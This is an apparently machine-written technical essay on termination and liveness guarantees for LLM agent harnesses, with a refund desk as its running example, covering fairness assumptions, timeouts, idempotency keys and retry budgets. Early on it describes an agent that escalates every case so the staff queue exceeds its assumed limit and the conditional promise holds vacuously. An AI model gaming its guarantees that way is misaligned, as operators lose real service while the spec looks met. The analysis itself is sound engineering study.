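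Researchers have tried to make such assumptions more realistic. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) allows for uncertain and imperfect operators, with a surveillance drone as its example. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) simulates a driver with ACT-R, a psychological model of perception and decision. It uses the simulation to learn a small automaton of what the driver may do, then looks for a strategy that succeeds against everything the automaton allows. The guarantee holds only if the real driver behaves as the automaton does. The researchers therefore plan to test each strategy against the full simulation and refine the automaton when a strategy fails, but they had not yet applied this loop. A refund desk could presumably start from simpler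 data, such as records of how long its staff take to pick up cases.

An assumption about people also creates a loophole. A promise of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is kept whenever the assumption is false, even if the system made it false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win as long as no player gets injured, then injures a player near the end of the match. Suppose the shop assumes that staff accept every case as long as fewer than 50 are waiting. An agent that escalates everything soon pushes the queue past 50, and from then on it keeps the promise whatever it does.

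Bloem and colleagues want systems to help the environment meet its assumptions where possible. They discuss one strict criterion under which the system must never prevent the environment from meeting them. For the refund desk, this would mean that the agent's own handoffs may never push the queue past 50. When the queue is at 50, this limit conflicts with the duty to hand over the next case that needs a person. The shop has to decide what happens to that case, and the fallback is the obvious candidate.

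### When cases arrive faster than staff clear them

Suppose 30 cases an hour enter the staff queue and the staff clear 24. The queue grows by six an hour, so after eight hours 48 cases are waiting. At 24 an hour, a new case waits two hours.

If staff take cases in the order of arrival, each one is eventually accepted, because only finitely many are ahead of it, so G (queued → F accepted) is true. But a case that arrives after $t$ hours has $6t$ cases ahead of it and waits $6t/24 = t/4$ hours, which grows without limit. Any deadline will therefore eventually be missed. For example, every case that arrives after the second hour misses a 30-minute deadline. If the staff go home with 48 cases waiting and the queue grows at the same rate the next day, that day ends with 96 cases waiting and a wait of four working hours.

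Priorities can make even the weak promise false. If 24 of the 30 cases each hour are urgent and staff always take urgent cases first, they have no time for the other six, which wait for as long as these rates last. If only 20 are urgent, staff have time for four of the ten ordinary cases each hour. They eventually reach every ordinary case, but after eight hours 48 are waiting and a new one waits 12 hours.

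Moving a case up after it has waited for a set time ensures again that everyone is eventually served, but it doesn't shorten the average wait. To do that, the shop needs more staff or fewer handoffs. If the 30 cases come from 100 requests an hour, the agent has to settle at least six more of those requests itself, and in practice a few more because cases arrive in bunches. A careless fallback, such as a reminder that opens a second ticket for every case older than an hour, lengthens the wait by adding to the arrivals.

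The queue also undermines the calculation of when to call. Li and colleagues treat T as given, which is reasonable for one driver in one car. On the refund desk, T includes the wait in the queue, so it is short in the morning and more than two hours by evening. A warning timed for the morning queue may therefore come too late in the evening. The agent could call earlier, but it would then also call about cases that would have resolved themselves, and those calls would lengthen the queue for the other cases.

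### Remote staff in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

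Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections because they wait for a response after making a request. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and increased its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

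Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving it. The 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic jams, so the total does not show how many were due to slow answers. A promise that each stopped car eventually moves on or gets help would have been true that evening, but it would not have helped the drivers stuck behind.

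The rule "nothing irreversible while waiting" is too weak for a car, because where the car waits also matters. Unlike a refund waiting in a queue, which does no harm to other refunds, a car waiting in an intersection holds up traffic. The United Nations regulation therefore requires manufacturers to make the car stop where the risk is lowest. Waymo eventually did something similar for its whole fleet when it directed its cars to pull over and park.

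Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge during the outage had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, the other route to a person, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes. Anyone who writes a fallback such as "if the queue is silent, phone the supervisor" should check whether the event that fills the queue also ties up the phone.

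First-come order would not have been the best rule for the stalled cars either, because some of them were blocking others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, points out that staff might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. Waymo's main fixes reduce the load on the queue. Its staff can now mark a region as being without power, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark traffic signals spike.

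## What must be assumed about schedulers, tools and networks

Suppose a refund request arrives and the machine that should run the agent never starts it. The resulting run is *received, received, received*, forever. This run violates the requirement G (request → F (done or refused or accepted by a person)) even if the agent's code is correct, because none of that code ever executes. Any proof of the requirement therefore needs an assumption that excludes this run.

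The minimum assumption is progress, which means that a system that can take a step eventually does. Van Glabbeek and Höfner note in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) that no interesting liveness property holds without it, and that authors often assume it without saying so. But progress is not enough for a desk with many customers. If the scheduler, the code that decides which agent runs next, never picks a particular request, that request stays in *received* even though the system keeps taking steps.

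### Weak and strong fairness

Fairness assumptions exclude runs in which the scheduler neglects somebody forever. They come in two strengths.

- **Weak fairness:** a step that stays possible is eventually taken. As a formula, G (G possible → F taken).
- **Strong fairness:** a step that is possible again and again is eventually taken. As a formula, G (G F possible → F taken).

Weak fairness is enough to ensure that work on the neglected request eventually starts. The work can start at every moment, so a run in which it never starts violates weak fairness.

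A shared lock requires a stronger assumption than weak fairness. Suppose agents A and B both have to lock a customer's record before changing it, and the lock goes *free, held by B, free, held by B* forever. A could take the lock whenever it is free, but B always takes it first. Weak fairness permits this run because A's step keeps becoming impossible, while strong fairness excludes it because the step is possible infinitely often. Specifications of real systems mix the two. One in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a set of proof tasks, assumes weak fairness for each processor's ordinary steps and strong fairness for acquiring locks.

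An engineer can ensure strong fairness by giving the lock a waiting list. Neither kind of fairness helps if B crashes while holding the lock, because A's step then never becomes possible again. *Token Coherence* (2026), which verifies a protocol for data that agents share, lists "no crash while holding the lock" among its assumptions and warns that this assumption may not hold in production. The remedy is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time.

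Van Glabbeek and Höfner think most fairness assumptions are too strong for general use and propose a weaker one called justness. Under justness, if some components can take a step together, at least one of them eventually takes part in some step. Their example is a woman in Paris who wants to eat a croissant while two people in London phone each other endlessly. Progress alone doesn't guarantee that she eats it, since the phone calls count as progress. Justness does, because the calls involve nothing she needs. On the refund desk, justness ensures that A eventually does something, however busy B is with other customers. It doesn't ensure that A gets the lock, because the lock takes part in B's steps too.

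### Whether a model will eventually choose to finish

An agent that could finish at every turn may keep choosing "search again", so that its run alternates between *working* and *waiting* forever. The scheduler is still fair, since the model gets its turn infinitely often. To exclude this run, one must assume strong fairness for the choice "finish" itself. Weak fairness is not enough, because the agent cannot finish while it waits for a tool.

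Xia and colleagues' tool declares every agent a "fair process", which gives weak fairness to the agent as a whole. They don't check liveness, but even if they did, this assumption would guarantee only that the reviewer keeps taking steps, which it could do by choosing "revise" every time.

Assuming strong fairness for every choice makes proofs easy, but it presupposes the answer to the operator's question of whether a desk that *can* always finish actually *will*. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, under this assumption, a goal in a system with finitely many states is inevitable exactly when it always remains reachable. In the notation used here, AG EF done then implies AF done.

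Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an example of how assuming fairness can go wrong. Bob phones Alice again and again, and each time she may pick up or do something else. All the usual fairness assumptions imply that Bob eventually gets through, but Alice may have broken up with him and never pick up. They conclude that assuming fairness is justified only in special cases, such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel.

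A scheduler can be one of the justified cases, because its developers can make it rotate through the waiting agents and can inspect it afterwards. Its choices also need not depend on the content of the requests. A language model, by contrast, has no built-in rule that it must eventually choose "finish". It chooses based on the history, which after ten fruitless searches contains ten examples of choosing to search.

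One might reply that models choose partly at random. If the probability of "finish" were at least 1% at every turn, endless searching would have probability zero. But the probability can fall as the run goes on. If it is 1/4 at the first turn, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the probability of never finishing is

$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12.$$

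The theorem about finite systems does not help either. Its general version requires every infinite run that misses the goal to return to some earlier state, and an agent whose history grows at every turn never returns to one.

Something like this falling probability occurs inside models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely next token, a small model looped in 30% of its responses, and the larger model it had learned from looped in 4%. Most models looped more often on harder problems.

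Part of their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the right next step has probability 0.7 in the training data and going back to the start has 0.3. If the model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it spreads the 0.7 over all five, so each gets 0.14. Going back is then the most likely single choice, and a model that always picks the most likely choice goes back every time. They also found that models assign a higher probability to continuing a repetition the longer it lasts. In a small model trained for the purpose, loops in one of every thousand training examples were enough to push the probability of going back towards 1.

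More randomness removed most of the looping, though the small models still wrote much longer responses than necessary. These were repetitions within a single piece of reasoning by models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The mechanism is still a good reason not to assume that an agent will eventually finish just because it has repeated chances to do so. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that agents also repeatedly called the same tool with identical arguments, for example to read a file that did not exist, and describes the loop detection added to the harness in response.

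Some software assumes, without stating it, that a model will eventually give a well-formed reply. One loop that Hou and colleagues found keeps asking a model for a plan until the reply has the right format. A turn limit enforced by the harness makes the assumption unnecessary, because the loop then ends even if no well-formed reply comes.

### Promises with a condition attached

The agent includes at least the model, but not the payment service, the network or the customer. A promise that depends on any of these has to take the form "if the environment meets A, the agent guarantees G", or A → G for short. Leaving A out is a common mistake. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translated thousands of published specifications for a proof checker. Some of the stated properties were false, but more often, whether a property was true depended on assumptions missing from the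 specification.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, show how to look for a missing A. They came across the problem while specifying hardware, but it fits the refund desk if "grant" is a payment and "cancel" is a hold placed by the shop's fraud service. The desk has two rules:

- G (request → X F grant): every request eventually gets a payment, starting from the next step.
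- G ((cancel or grant) → X not grant): after a hold or a payment, the desk may not pay in the next step.

No desk can satisfy both rules if the fraud service places a hold at every step, because the second rule then forbids payment forever and the first rule fails. We therefore need some assumption about the holds, and there are many candidates.

| Assumption | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G not cancel | there is never a hold | sufficient, but the desk could then ignore holds altogether |
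| G F not cancel | moments without a hold keep coming | sufficient, but restricts the fraud service even when nobody wants a refund |
| G (request → F not cancel) | each request has a moment without a hold, at the time or later | too weak |
| G (request → X F not cancel) | each request has a *later* moment without a hold | sufficient |
| G (request → X F (not cancel or grant)) | the same, unless the desk has paid by then | sufficient, and asks still less of the fraud service |

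The third assumption is too weak to guarantee that every request is paid, though it looks reasonable. The desk must decide whether to pay in a step before it sees that step's requests and holds. Suppose a request arrives in step 0 with no hold. If the desk does not pay in step 1, a permanent hold begins in that step and the request is never paid. If the desk does pay in step 1, a second request arrives in that step, again with no hold, and the permanent hold begins in step 2. The desk can't pay in step 2 because it paid in step 1, and the hold blocks payment after that, so the second request is never paid. The fraud service still satisfies the assumption in both cases, because each request had a moment without a hold.

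A should be as weak as possible, because the guarantee doesn't apply wherever A fails. But there may be no single weakest choice. Chatterjee and colleagues find infinitely many sufficient assumptions between the third and the fourth alone. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game between system and environment. It first forbids as few of the environment's moves as it can, then requires fairness for some of the rest, meaning that if the environment could make one of these moves infinitely often, it must do so. Finding the smallest set of such moves is computationally hard, so they settle for a set from which no move can be dropped.

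The result can also be hard to read, which is a serious drawback if the shop has to ask the fraud service whether it is true. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate short formulas instead. Given a counterstrategy, their tool proposes assumptions that exclude it. A person can choose one, and the tool then looks for the next counterstrategy. In a variant of the example above, the environment wins by keeping both the request and the cancel signal on. One candidate assumption is that the request signal turns off again and again. Adding it excludes that strategy, but the environment still wins by keeping the cancel signal on, so the search continues.

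### Keeping the promise by breaking its condition

Alur and colleagues discard candidate assumptions that contradict what is already assumed, because every system would satisfy the specification if A could never hold. A subtler danger is that the system itself makes A false, as in the injured-player trick from the previous section.

Bloem and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm that looks for any way to satisfy the formula can produce a desk that never answers, without anyone intending harm. Suppose the shop assumes that a regular customer keeps sending requests forever and never sends a new one before the last has been answered. The specification requires the desk to answer each request in the next step if this assumption holds. A desk that never answers satisfies the specification because, after her first request, the customer either waits forever, so the requests stop, or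 sends another too early. Either way the assumption is false, so the specification doesn't require the desk to answer.

A common variant of the method closes this loophole by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept to its own safety assumptions. The silent desk then fails, because it misses its deadline before the customer has done anything wrong. But the variant doesn't help if the desk only has to answer *eventually*, because there is no moment at which silence violates that guarantee. The same is true of a guarantee that a task will eventually end.

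A stricter remedy is to accept an assumption A only if the environment could satisfy it whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues describe this as a rather strong condition, and Chatterjee and colleagues build it into their method. The assumption about the customer fails because she cannot satisfy it if the desk stays silent. "Every hold is eventually lifted" passes because the fraud service can lift its holds without the desk's help.

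Even when the agent did not cause assumption A to fail, the failure can release the system from too much. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which is allowed to stop serving every plane once there are too many. If the refund desk's A is "the payment service answers every call", one lost reply permanently frees the agent from its duties to all customers. It is better to write the condition separately for each request, so that a lost reply excuses only the refund it belongs to.

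### Tools that may never answer

Two of the thirty properties of Allegrini and colleagues carry the label "fairness":

- **HP13:** AG (call to a remote agent → AF response)
- **HP14:** AG (call to a tool server → AF response)

HP13 and HP14 have the same form as HP1, the promise that every user gets a reply, but the host agent cannot make somebody else's server respond. They belong in A, so the claim becomes "if HP13 and HP14 hold, then HP1 holds". Allegrini and colleagues call the requirement an "assumption" when they explain it. Elsewhere they say it verifies the availability of communication under attack, which is wrong, because writing down a formula does not make an attacker's server reply.

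These are also not fairness assumptions in the sense defined above. A crashed server cannot take a reply step, so a run in which it stays silent forever is still strongly fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call a step "blocking" if it needs the environment to take part, and even their progress assumption does not cover such steps.

How often tool calls fail to return depends on the command. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "return assumption" for the assumption that every tool call comes back within a bounded time with its action done. They ran 125 command-line commands that ask a question before acting, at a terminal where nobody typed, and 123 hung. In the logs of one development team, by contrast, the harness ended only 81 of 52,953 shell calls at a time limit, and a third of those 81 were loops that the agent had written to wait for a build or similar work.

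### What a timeout can and cannot do

If the payment service has not replied after 30 seconds, a timeout lets the harness record "no answer" and return the request to *working*. The promise G (waiting for a tool → F working) then no longer depends on the payment service. It requires only that the clock advances and that the scheduler is weakly fair to the harness, since the timeout step stays possible until the harness takes it. If "response" in HP14 includes the harness's own "no answer", HP14 no longer has to be assumed, because the harness can guarantee it.

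Harnesses differ widely in how they handle long-running commands. Of the eight that Yang and colleagues tested, mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds, Claude Code moves it to the background after two minutes, and three others have no time limit. Killing a program on the same machine ensures that it has stopped, but a request to a payment service may already have been sent, and giving up on the reply does not cancel it.

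When the timeout expires, the harness therefore can't tell a slow service from a dead one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that can look identical from outside, even after the agent has checked and found nothing. Applying this analysis to a refund gives the following numbers of payments.

| What the desk does | The first call never ran | The first call is still on its way | The first call worked, but is not visible yet |
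|---|---|---|---|
| waits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| pays again as a new call | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| repeats the call with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the list of payments again before retrying cannot work in general as a precaution.

1. Take any policy that, when the first call never ran, always completes the refund within some time T. It can do so only by paying again within that time.
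2. Now suppose the first call did not fail but is still on its way, and will take effect later than T plus the time that new payments take to appear in the list.
3. Until the retry, every check gives the same result in both cases. The policy therefore pays again here too.
4. The first payment then arrives, and the customer has been paid twice.

If the payment service guarantees a maximum delay, the desk can wait that long, check once more, and know whether the payment went through. Few services document a maximum delay. In Li's experiments, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, because checking revealed that it had succeeded. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the timed-out call was still on its way.

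The third row of the table uses an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key and returns the original result for any repeats, so a first call that arrives late does no harm. When Li let every action accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Some operations need no key because repeating them has no further effect. In Li's test environment this is true of refunds but not of charges, and a real shop should check which operations its payment service handles this way.

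All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first call without a key or changed the key on the retry. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt contained no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when it also contained an invalid "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes. Having the harness create the key once and store it with the request is safer. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead derives the key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a block of time. If the harness recomputes the key after the block has ended, or the model has reworded the content, the key changes and the retry looks like a new payment.

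Keys also reintroduce an assumption about time, because services do not keep them forever. In the contract that Liu and colleagues simulate, the service keeps keys for 24 hours, so a retry after a two-day outage would have no protection.

### When delays have no known limit

The same uncertainty affects agents that have to agree with one another. Suppose two copies of the refund agent run in different data centres and must agree which of them pays each refund. If one stops responding and the other takes over, both may pay the same refund, but if the other waits and the first has crashed, neither pays it.

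Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that in an asynchronous system, where messages and processes may be arbitrarily slow, no deterministic method can always achieve agreement, validity and termination if even one process may crash. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) defines agreement as all working participants deciding the same value, validity as deciding on a value if everyone proposed it, and termination as every working participant eventually deciding. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) explains that the proof depends on the inability to tell a slow process from a dead one, which lets an imagined adversary postpone the decision forever. A deterministic method that guarantees agreement and validity in such a system therefore has at least one possible run that never reaches a decision, so "AF decided" is false, although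 the theorem does not imply that agents will usually fail to agree.

Assuming slightly more about time restores the guarantee. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed that agreement is possible under partial synchrony. *μACP* (2026) adopts a version for messages between agents in which, after some unknown moment, every message on a stable channel arrives within a fixed time Δ. It also assumes that fewer than half the agents crash. A method can cope with an unknown limit on delivery time by lengthening its timeouts after every failed round. The timeouts eventually become long enough, although no participant can tell when they have.

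The safety half of the promise must therefore hold however long messages take, and only the "eventually" half may depend on timing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) divides its specification of agreement between agents this way. Two agents must never commit to incompatible actions, whatever the timing, but each is guaranteed to end in "committed" or "failed" only under partial synchrony. Software checks of the specification are still to come.

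Partial synchrony is enough for reaching agreement, but not for issuing a refund safely without an idempotency key. In the usual agreement methods, each message includes its round number, so participants can ignore a vote that arrives late. A payment request that arrives late still moves money, unless it has a key that lets the payment company recognize it as a duplicate. Without a key or a known maximum delay, the desk can stop retrying and hand the case to a person with the payment marked "outcome unknown". This still meets the requirement to finish the task or hand it over, provided staff accept the case. An employee can then ask the payment company whether the refund went through.

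## Retries, budgets and deadlines

Once every payment carries a key, the refund desk can retry safely, but safe retries may still never succeed. The previous section gave an example in which the chance of finishing shrinks so fast that half of all runs never end. A floor under that chance excludes such runs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened before it. The probability that the first $n$ attempts all fail is then at most $(1-\delta)^n$, which tends to zero, so the task ends with probability 1. If $N$ is the number of attempts it takes, the average is

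$$E[N] = \sum_{n \ge 0} P(N > n) \le \sum_{n \ge 0} (1-\delta)^n = \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.2, the desk needs at most five attempts on average.

Reaching done with probability 1 is a slightly weaker guarantee than AF done. AF done is false because a run in which every attempt fails is still possible, even though it has probability zero. An operator can ignore the difference if each attempt really does have at least some fixed, nonzero chance of success.

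### Four stages and the 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply this reasoning to software that a language model writes and an automatic verifier checks. The work has four stages: write the code, compile it, find loop invariants (facts that stay true each time round a loop, which the verifier needs), and prove the result correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries the same stage again. Each stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, which is 13.3 attempts for δ = 0.3, 8 for 0.5 and 5 for 0.8. If the stages have different success rates and δ is the lowest of them, 4/δ is an upper bound on the average.

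The average number of attempts is a poor guide to where to set a limit. The pipeline is unfinished after $k$ attempts if fewer than four of them succeeded. With δ = 0.5, about 1% of runs are still unfinished after 16 attempts, which is twice the average number.

Dantas and colleagues simulated 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ, and the averages closely matched the formula. The simulations used no language model and drew their waiting times from the distribution the theorem assumes, so the match confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how agents behave.

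They list published success rates for single attempts, between 36% and 88%, to show which values of δ are realistic. GPT-4, for example, repaired 54.3% of the security flaws in one dataset at the first attempt. This is a rate across many tasks, whereas δ is the chance of success on each attempt at one task. If the model could always repair 54.3% of the flaws and never repair the rest, the first attempt would give the same figure, and more attempts would repair nothing further.

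### When some tasks are impossible

Suppose 10% of refund requests can never succeed, perhaps because the customer's card account no longer exists, and the desk cannot tell which ones they are. For all other requests, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. After $n$ failures, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{impossible} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^n}.$$

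| Failures so far | Chance that the request is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 51% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 91% | 1.9% |

Each failure is now evidence that the request is impossible, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls towards zero. A desk that retries until it succeeds will retry 10% of its requests forever. Its average number of attempts per request is therefore infinite, although the requests that can succeed need only five on average.

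The desk should therefore stop at some point and hand over. Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is greater than the cost of an attempt divided by the cost of a handoff. If an attempt costs a tenth as much as a handoff, that threshold is 10%. The desk should then try again after nine failures, when the next attempt has a 10.9% chance of success, but hand over after ten, when the chance is 9.8%.

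About half the requests that staff then receive are impossible, and the agent was merely unlucky on the rest. Raising the limit from ten attempts to 20 would cut the share of requests handed over from 20% to 11%, but the agent would make 1.4 more attempts per request on average, most of them on requests that cannot succeed. This may still be worthwhile when the staff queue is long and handoffs are expensive.

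The 10% and the 0.2 are invented, but a shop can check its own log for the same pattern by measuring how often the next attempt succeeds among requests that have already failed $n$ times. If that share falls as $n$ grows, a single δ estimated from first attempts is too high. Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring the measured success rate and, if it drops, resetting the model's context or changing its randomness setting. This could help if the agent's own history causes the failures, but not if the cause is external, such as a closed card account.

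An error message is often a better guide to whether a retry could work than the number of failures. "Account closed" means the refund can't go through, while "service busy" is almost no evidence about whether it can. In Wei's proposed design, Graph Harness, a step that fails because of a network timeout or a rate limit may be worth repeating, but a step that fails because something it depends on is missing goes straight to *failed*.

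### Deadlines that a log can refute

No finite log can refute "the request ends with probability 1", just as none can refute "the request eventually ends". With a deadline, the promise becomes a safety property:

G (request → F≤48h (done or refused or accepted by a person))

Here F≤48h means "at some point within the next 48 hours". If a request arrives at 9:00 on Monday and the log shows it still in *working* at 9:01 on Wednesday, the desk has broken the promise. The log can show this only if it records the time and continues past the deadline. If the log stops on Tuesday with the request unfinished, a reader can't tell whether the desk kept the promise.

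The harness can prevent a violation only if it can bring about one of the permitted outcomes by itself. It can't make the payment service pay by Wednesday or make an employee accept the case, but it can tell the customer that the shop has not reached a decision. An operator who wants a deadline that holds even when the staff are away therefore has to add this message to the list of permitted outcomes.

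Declaring a deadline does not enforce it, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own software. All 69 task loops in their catalogue declared a time limit. The harness displayed the limit and recorded it in the results, but checked it only before each attempt. In one loop with a 120-second limit, a single attempt ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

Fixing this revealed that the time limit was also too short in 65 of the 69 loops. Those loops allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, leaving time for only about one. Every test had passed because the demonstration program used in testing needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt.

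The new limits allow 90 seconds per attempt, somewhat above the 75th percentile of 31 measured attempts. The slowest attempt took 271 seconds, but a limit based on that figure would almost never take effect before the limit on the number of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask, for any declared limit, which test fails if someone deletes the code that enforces it, since a limit without such a test is only nominal.

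### How little a cap proves

The simplest way to guarantee that a loop ends is to cap the number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studies a loop in which one model drafts an answer, another criticises it and the first revises. The loop stops if the critic approves, if successive drafts barely differ in meaning, if a quality score stops rising, or if it reaches $T_{max}$ rounds. Shrivastava proves in a termination theorem that the loop always ends within $T_{max}$ rounds. The proof is that the round counter rises by one each round and no setting can switch off the stop at $T_{max}$.

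The proof doesn't depend on what the drafts contain, so the theorem would hold even for a writer that produced random letters. An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that each revision brings the drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor, so that they settle on a single answer. Shrivastava withdrew this claim because nobody has shown that language models behave that way.

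The experiments used 60 test questions, with a small model in both roles. A loop that relied on the critic's approval to stop still ran for the full six rounds on average. Stopping when the drafts stopped changing took 3.9 rounds and used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. But the first draft also scored about as well as the sixth, so a loop can stop without having improved the answer. Choosing the best round in hindsight would have added 0.115 to a score between 0 and 1, though that figure is probably too high because the same noisy scores were used to select the best round and measure the gain.

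Liu (2026) proves a similar theorem in *λ_A* for a small formal language that describes agents, and checks the proofs by computer. A loop with a limit of $n$ steps ends within $n$ steps, whether or not the agent calls its "terminate" tool. The theorem assumes that every model call and tool call returns, so a step limit does not replace timeouts.

In this language, a loop that runs out of steps returns whatever text it has so far. A loop that finishes also returns text, so the program that started the agent can't tell from the result alone which happened. The harness has to record separately that the step limit ended the run, or a half-finished refund could be mistaken for a completed one.

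Liu also derives a cost limit by multiplying the number of steps by the price of the most expensive call. In the paper's example, 20 steps at one cent each cost at most 20 cents. This limit counts one paid call per step, but a step can contain both a model call and a tool call, and the paper's validation allows for two calls. The limit also has to use the price of the last model call, because the history grows with each step and providers charge for its length.

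### Adding up the limits of a plan

Termination proofs for capped loops use a decreasing measure, a whole number that falls with every round and cannot go below zero. The measure for a single loop is the number of rounds left. For a plan with several steps, it can be the total number of rounds left across all the steps.

Wei does this for time. Each step $v$ of a Graph Harness plan has a timeout $\tau_v$ and a number of retries $b_v$, so it runs at most $b_v + 1$ times. All the steps together take at most

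$$\sum_v \tau_v (b_v + 1).$$

For a refund, the limits might look like this:

| Step | Timeout | Retries | Longest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 30 s | 2 | 90 s |
| pay the refund | 60 s | 1 | 120 s |
| email a receipt | 20 s | 2 | 60 s |

The plan takes at most 270 seconds, even if every attempt runs to its timeout. Any pauses between retries add to this total, since the formula doesn't include them. The plan finishes sooner if some steps can run at the same time.

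If the payment needs a manager's approval, the bound also includes a time limit for the manager. With a limit of four hours, the plan takes at most four hours and 270 seconds. If the manager never responds, the approval request ends in the state *cancelled*. The plan has ended on time, but nobody has decided on the refund or taken over the case, so the harness still has to hand the case to a person.

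The proof is only a sketch, and it omits the case where a step needs the result of an earlier step that failed. The later step can never start, so it would wait forever unless the harness has a rule for cancelling it. The bound also covers only one fixed plan. If the harness replaces the plan, the new one gets its own 270 seconds, so the number of plans needs a limit too.

### Repairs that reopen finished steps

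Wei's bound depends on finished steps staying finished, but sometimes a step fails because an earlier one went wrong. If the lookup found the wrong order, the payment may fail however often the desk retries it, and it makes more sense to repeat the lookup.

When a step has used up its attempts, Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness can carry out a repair, which reopens an earlier step and everything that depends on it. The reopened steps get their full number of attempts back, because a step with no attempts left could not run. Since a repair can raise the number of attempts left, that number is no longer a decreasing measure.

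Bhardwaj and colleagues reject giving each step its own repair budget. In their example, two steps, P and Q, can reopen each other. Each may order one repair, but reopening a step restores its repair budget along with its attempts, so P and Q could keep reopening each other forever.

1. P fails and reopens Q. P now has no repairs left, and Q has one.
2. Q fails and reopens P. Q has no repairs left, but P has its repair back.
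3. P fails and reopens Q, which gets its repair back. The position is the same as after the first repair.

The cycle can repeat forever without either step exceeding its budget, because the repair budgets are restored. If they were not, P and Q could order only two repairs between them, and the run would end. Per-step budgets therefore do not by themselves cause the endless cycle.

The paper's definitions exclude this pair, since a step may reopen only earlier steps, but they still let a single step cause the problem. A payment step that reopens the lookup also reopens itself, because the payment depends on the lookup. If reopening restored the payment step's repair budget, it could order repairs forever.

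Bhardwaj and colleagues instead use one budget of $R$ repairs for the whole run, which never resets. The harness counts past repairs from its permanent log, because a counter in memory would return to zero after a crash. When they replaced the log count with a counter in memory, the test for this case never finished.

To prove that a run ends, they use a pair of numbers as the measure:

(repairs left, attempts left)

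The pair with fewer repairs left is smaller. When two pairs have the same number of repairs left, the one with fewer attempts left is smaller.

- An attempt leaves the repairs unchanged and lowers the attempts by one, so the pair gets smaller.
- A repair may raise the attempts, but it lowers the repairs by one, so the pair gets smaller here too.

The pair can't shrink forever. At most $R$ repairs divide the run into at most $R + 1$ rounds, and if step $v$ may make $m_v$ attempts, no round contains more than $\sum_v m_v$ of them. The total number of attempts is therefore at most

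$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v.$$

For a refund with three steps, three attempts each and R = 2, this gives 3 × 9 = 27. In the worst case, the lookup and the payment succeed only at the third attempt, the email fails three times, and the email step then reopens the lookup. The pair falls from (2, 9) to (2, 0), jumps to (1, 9), falls to (1, 0), jumps to (0, 9) and ends at (0, 0). Without repairs, the limit would be nine.

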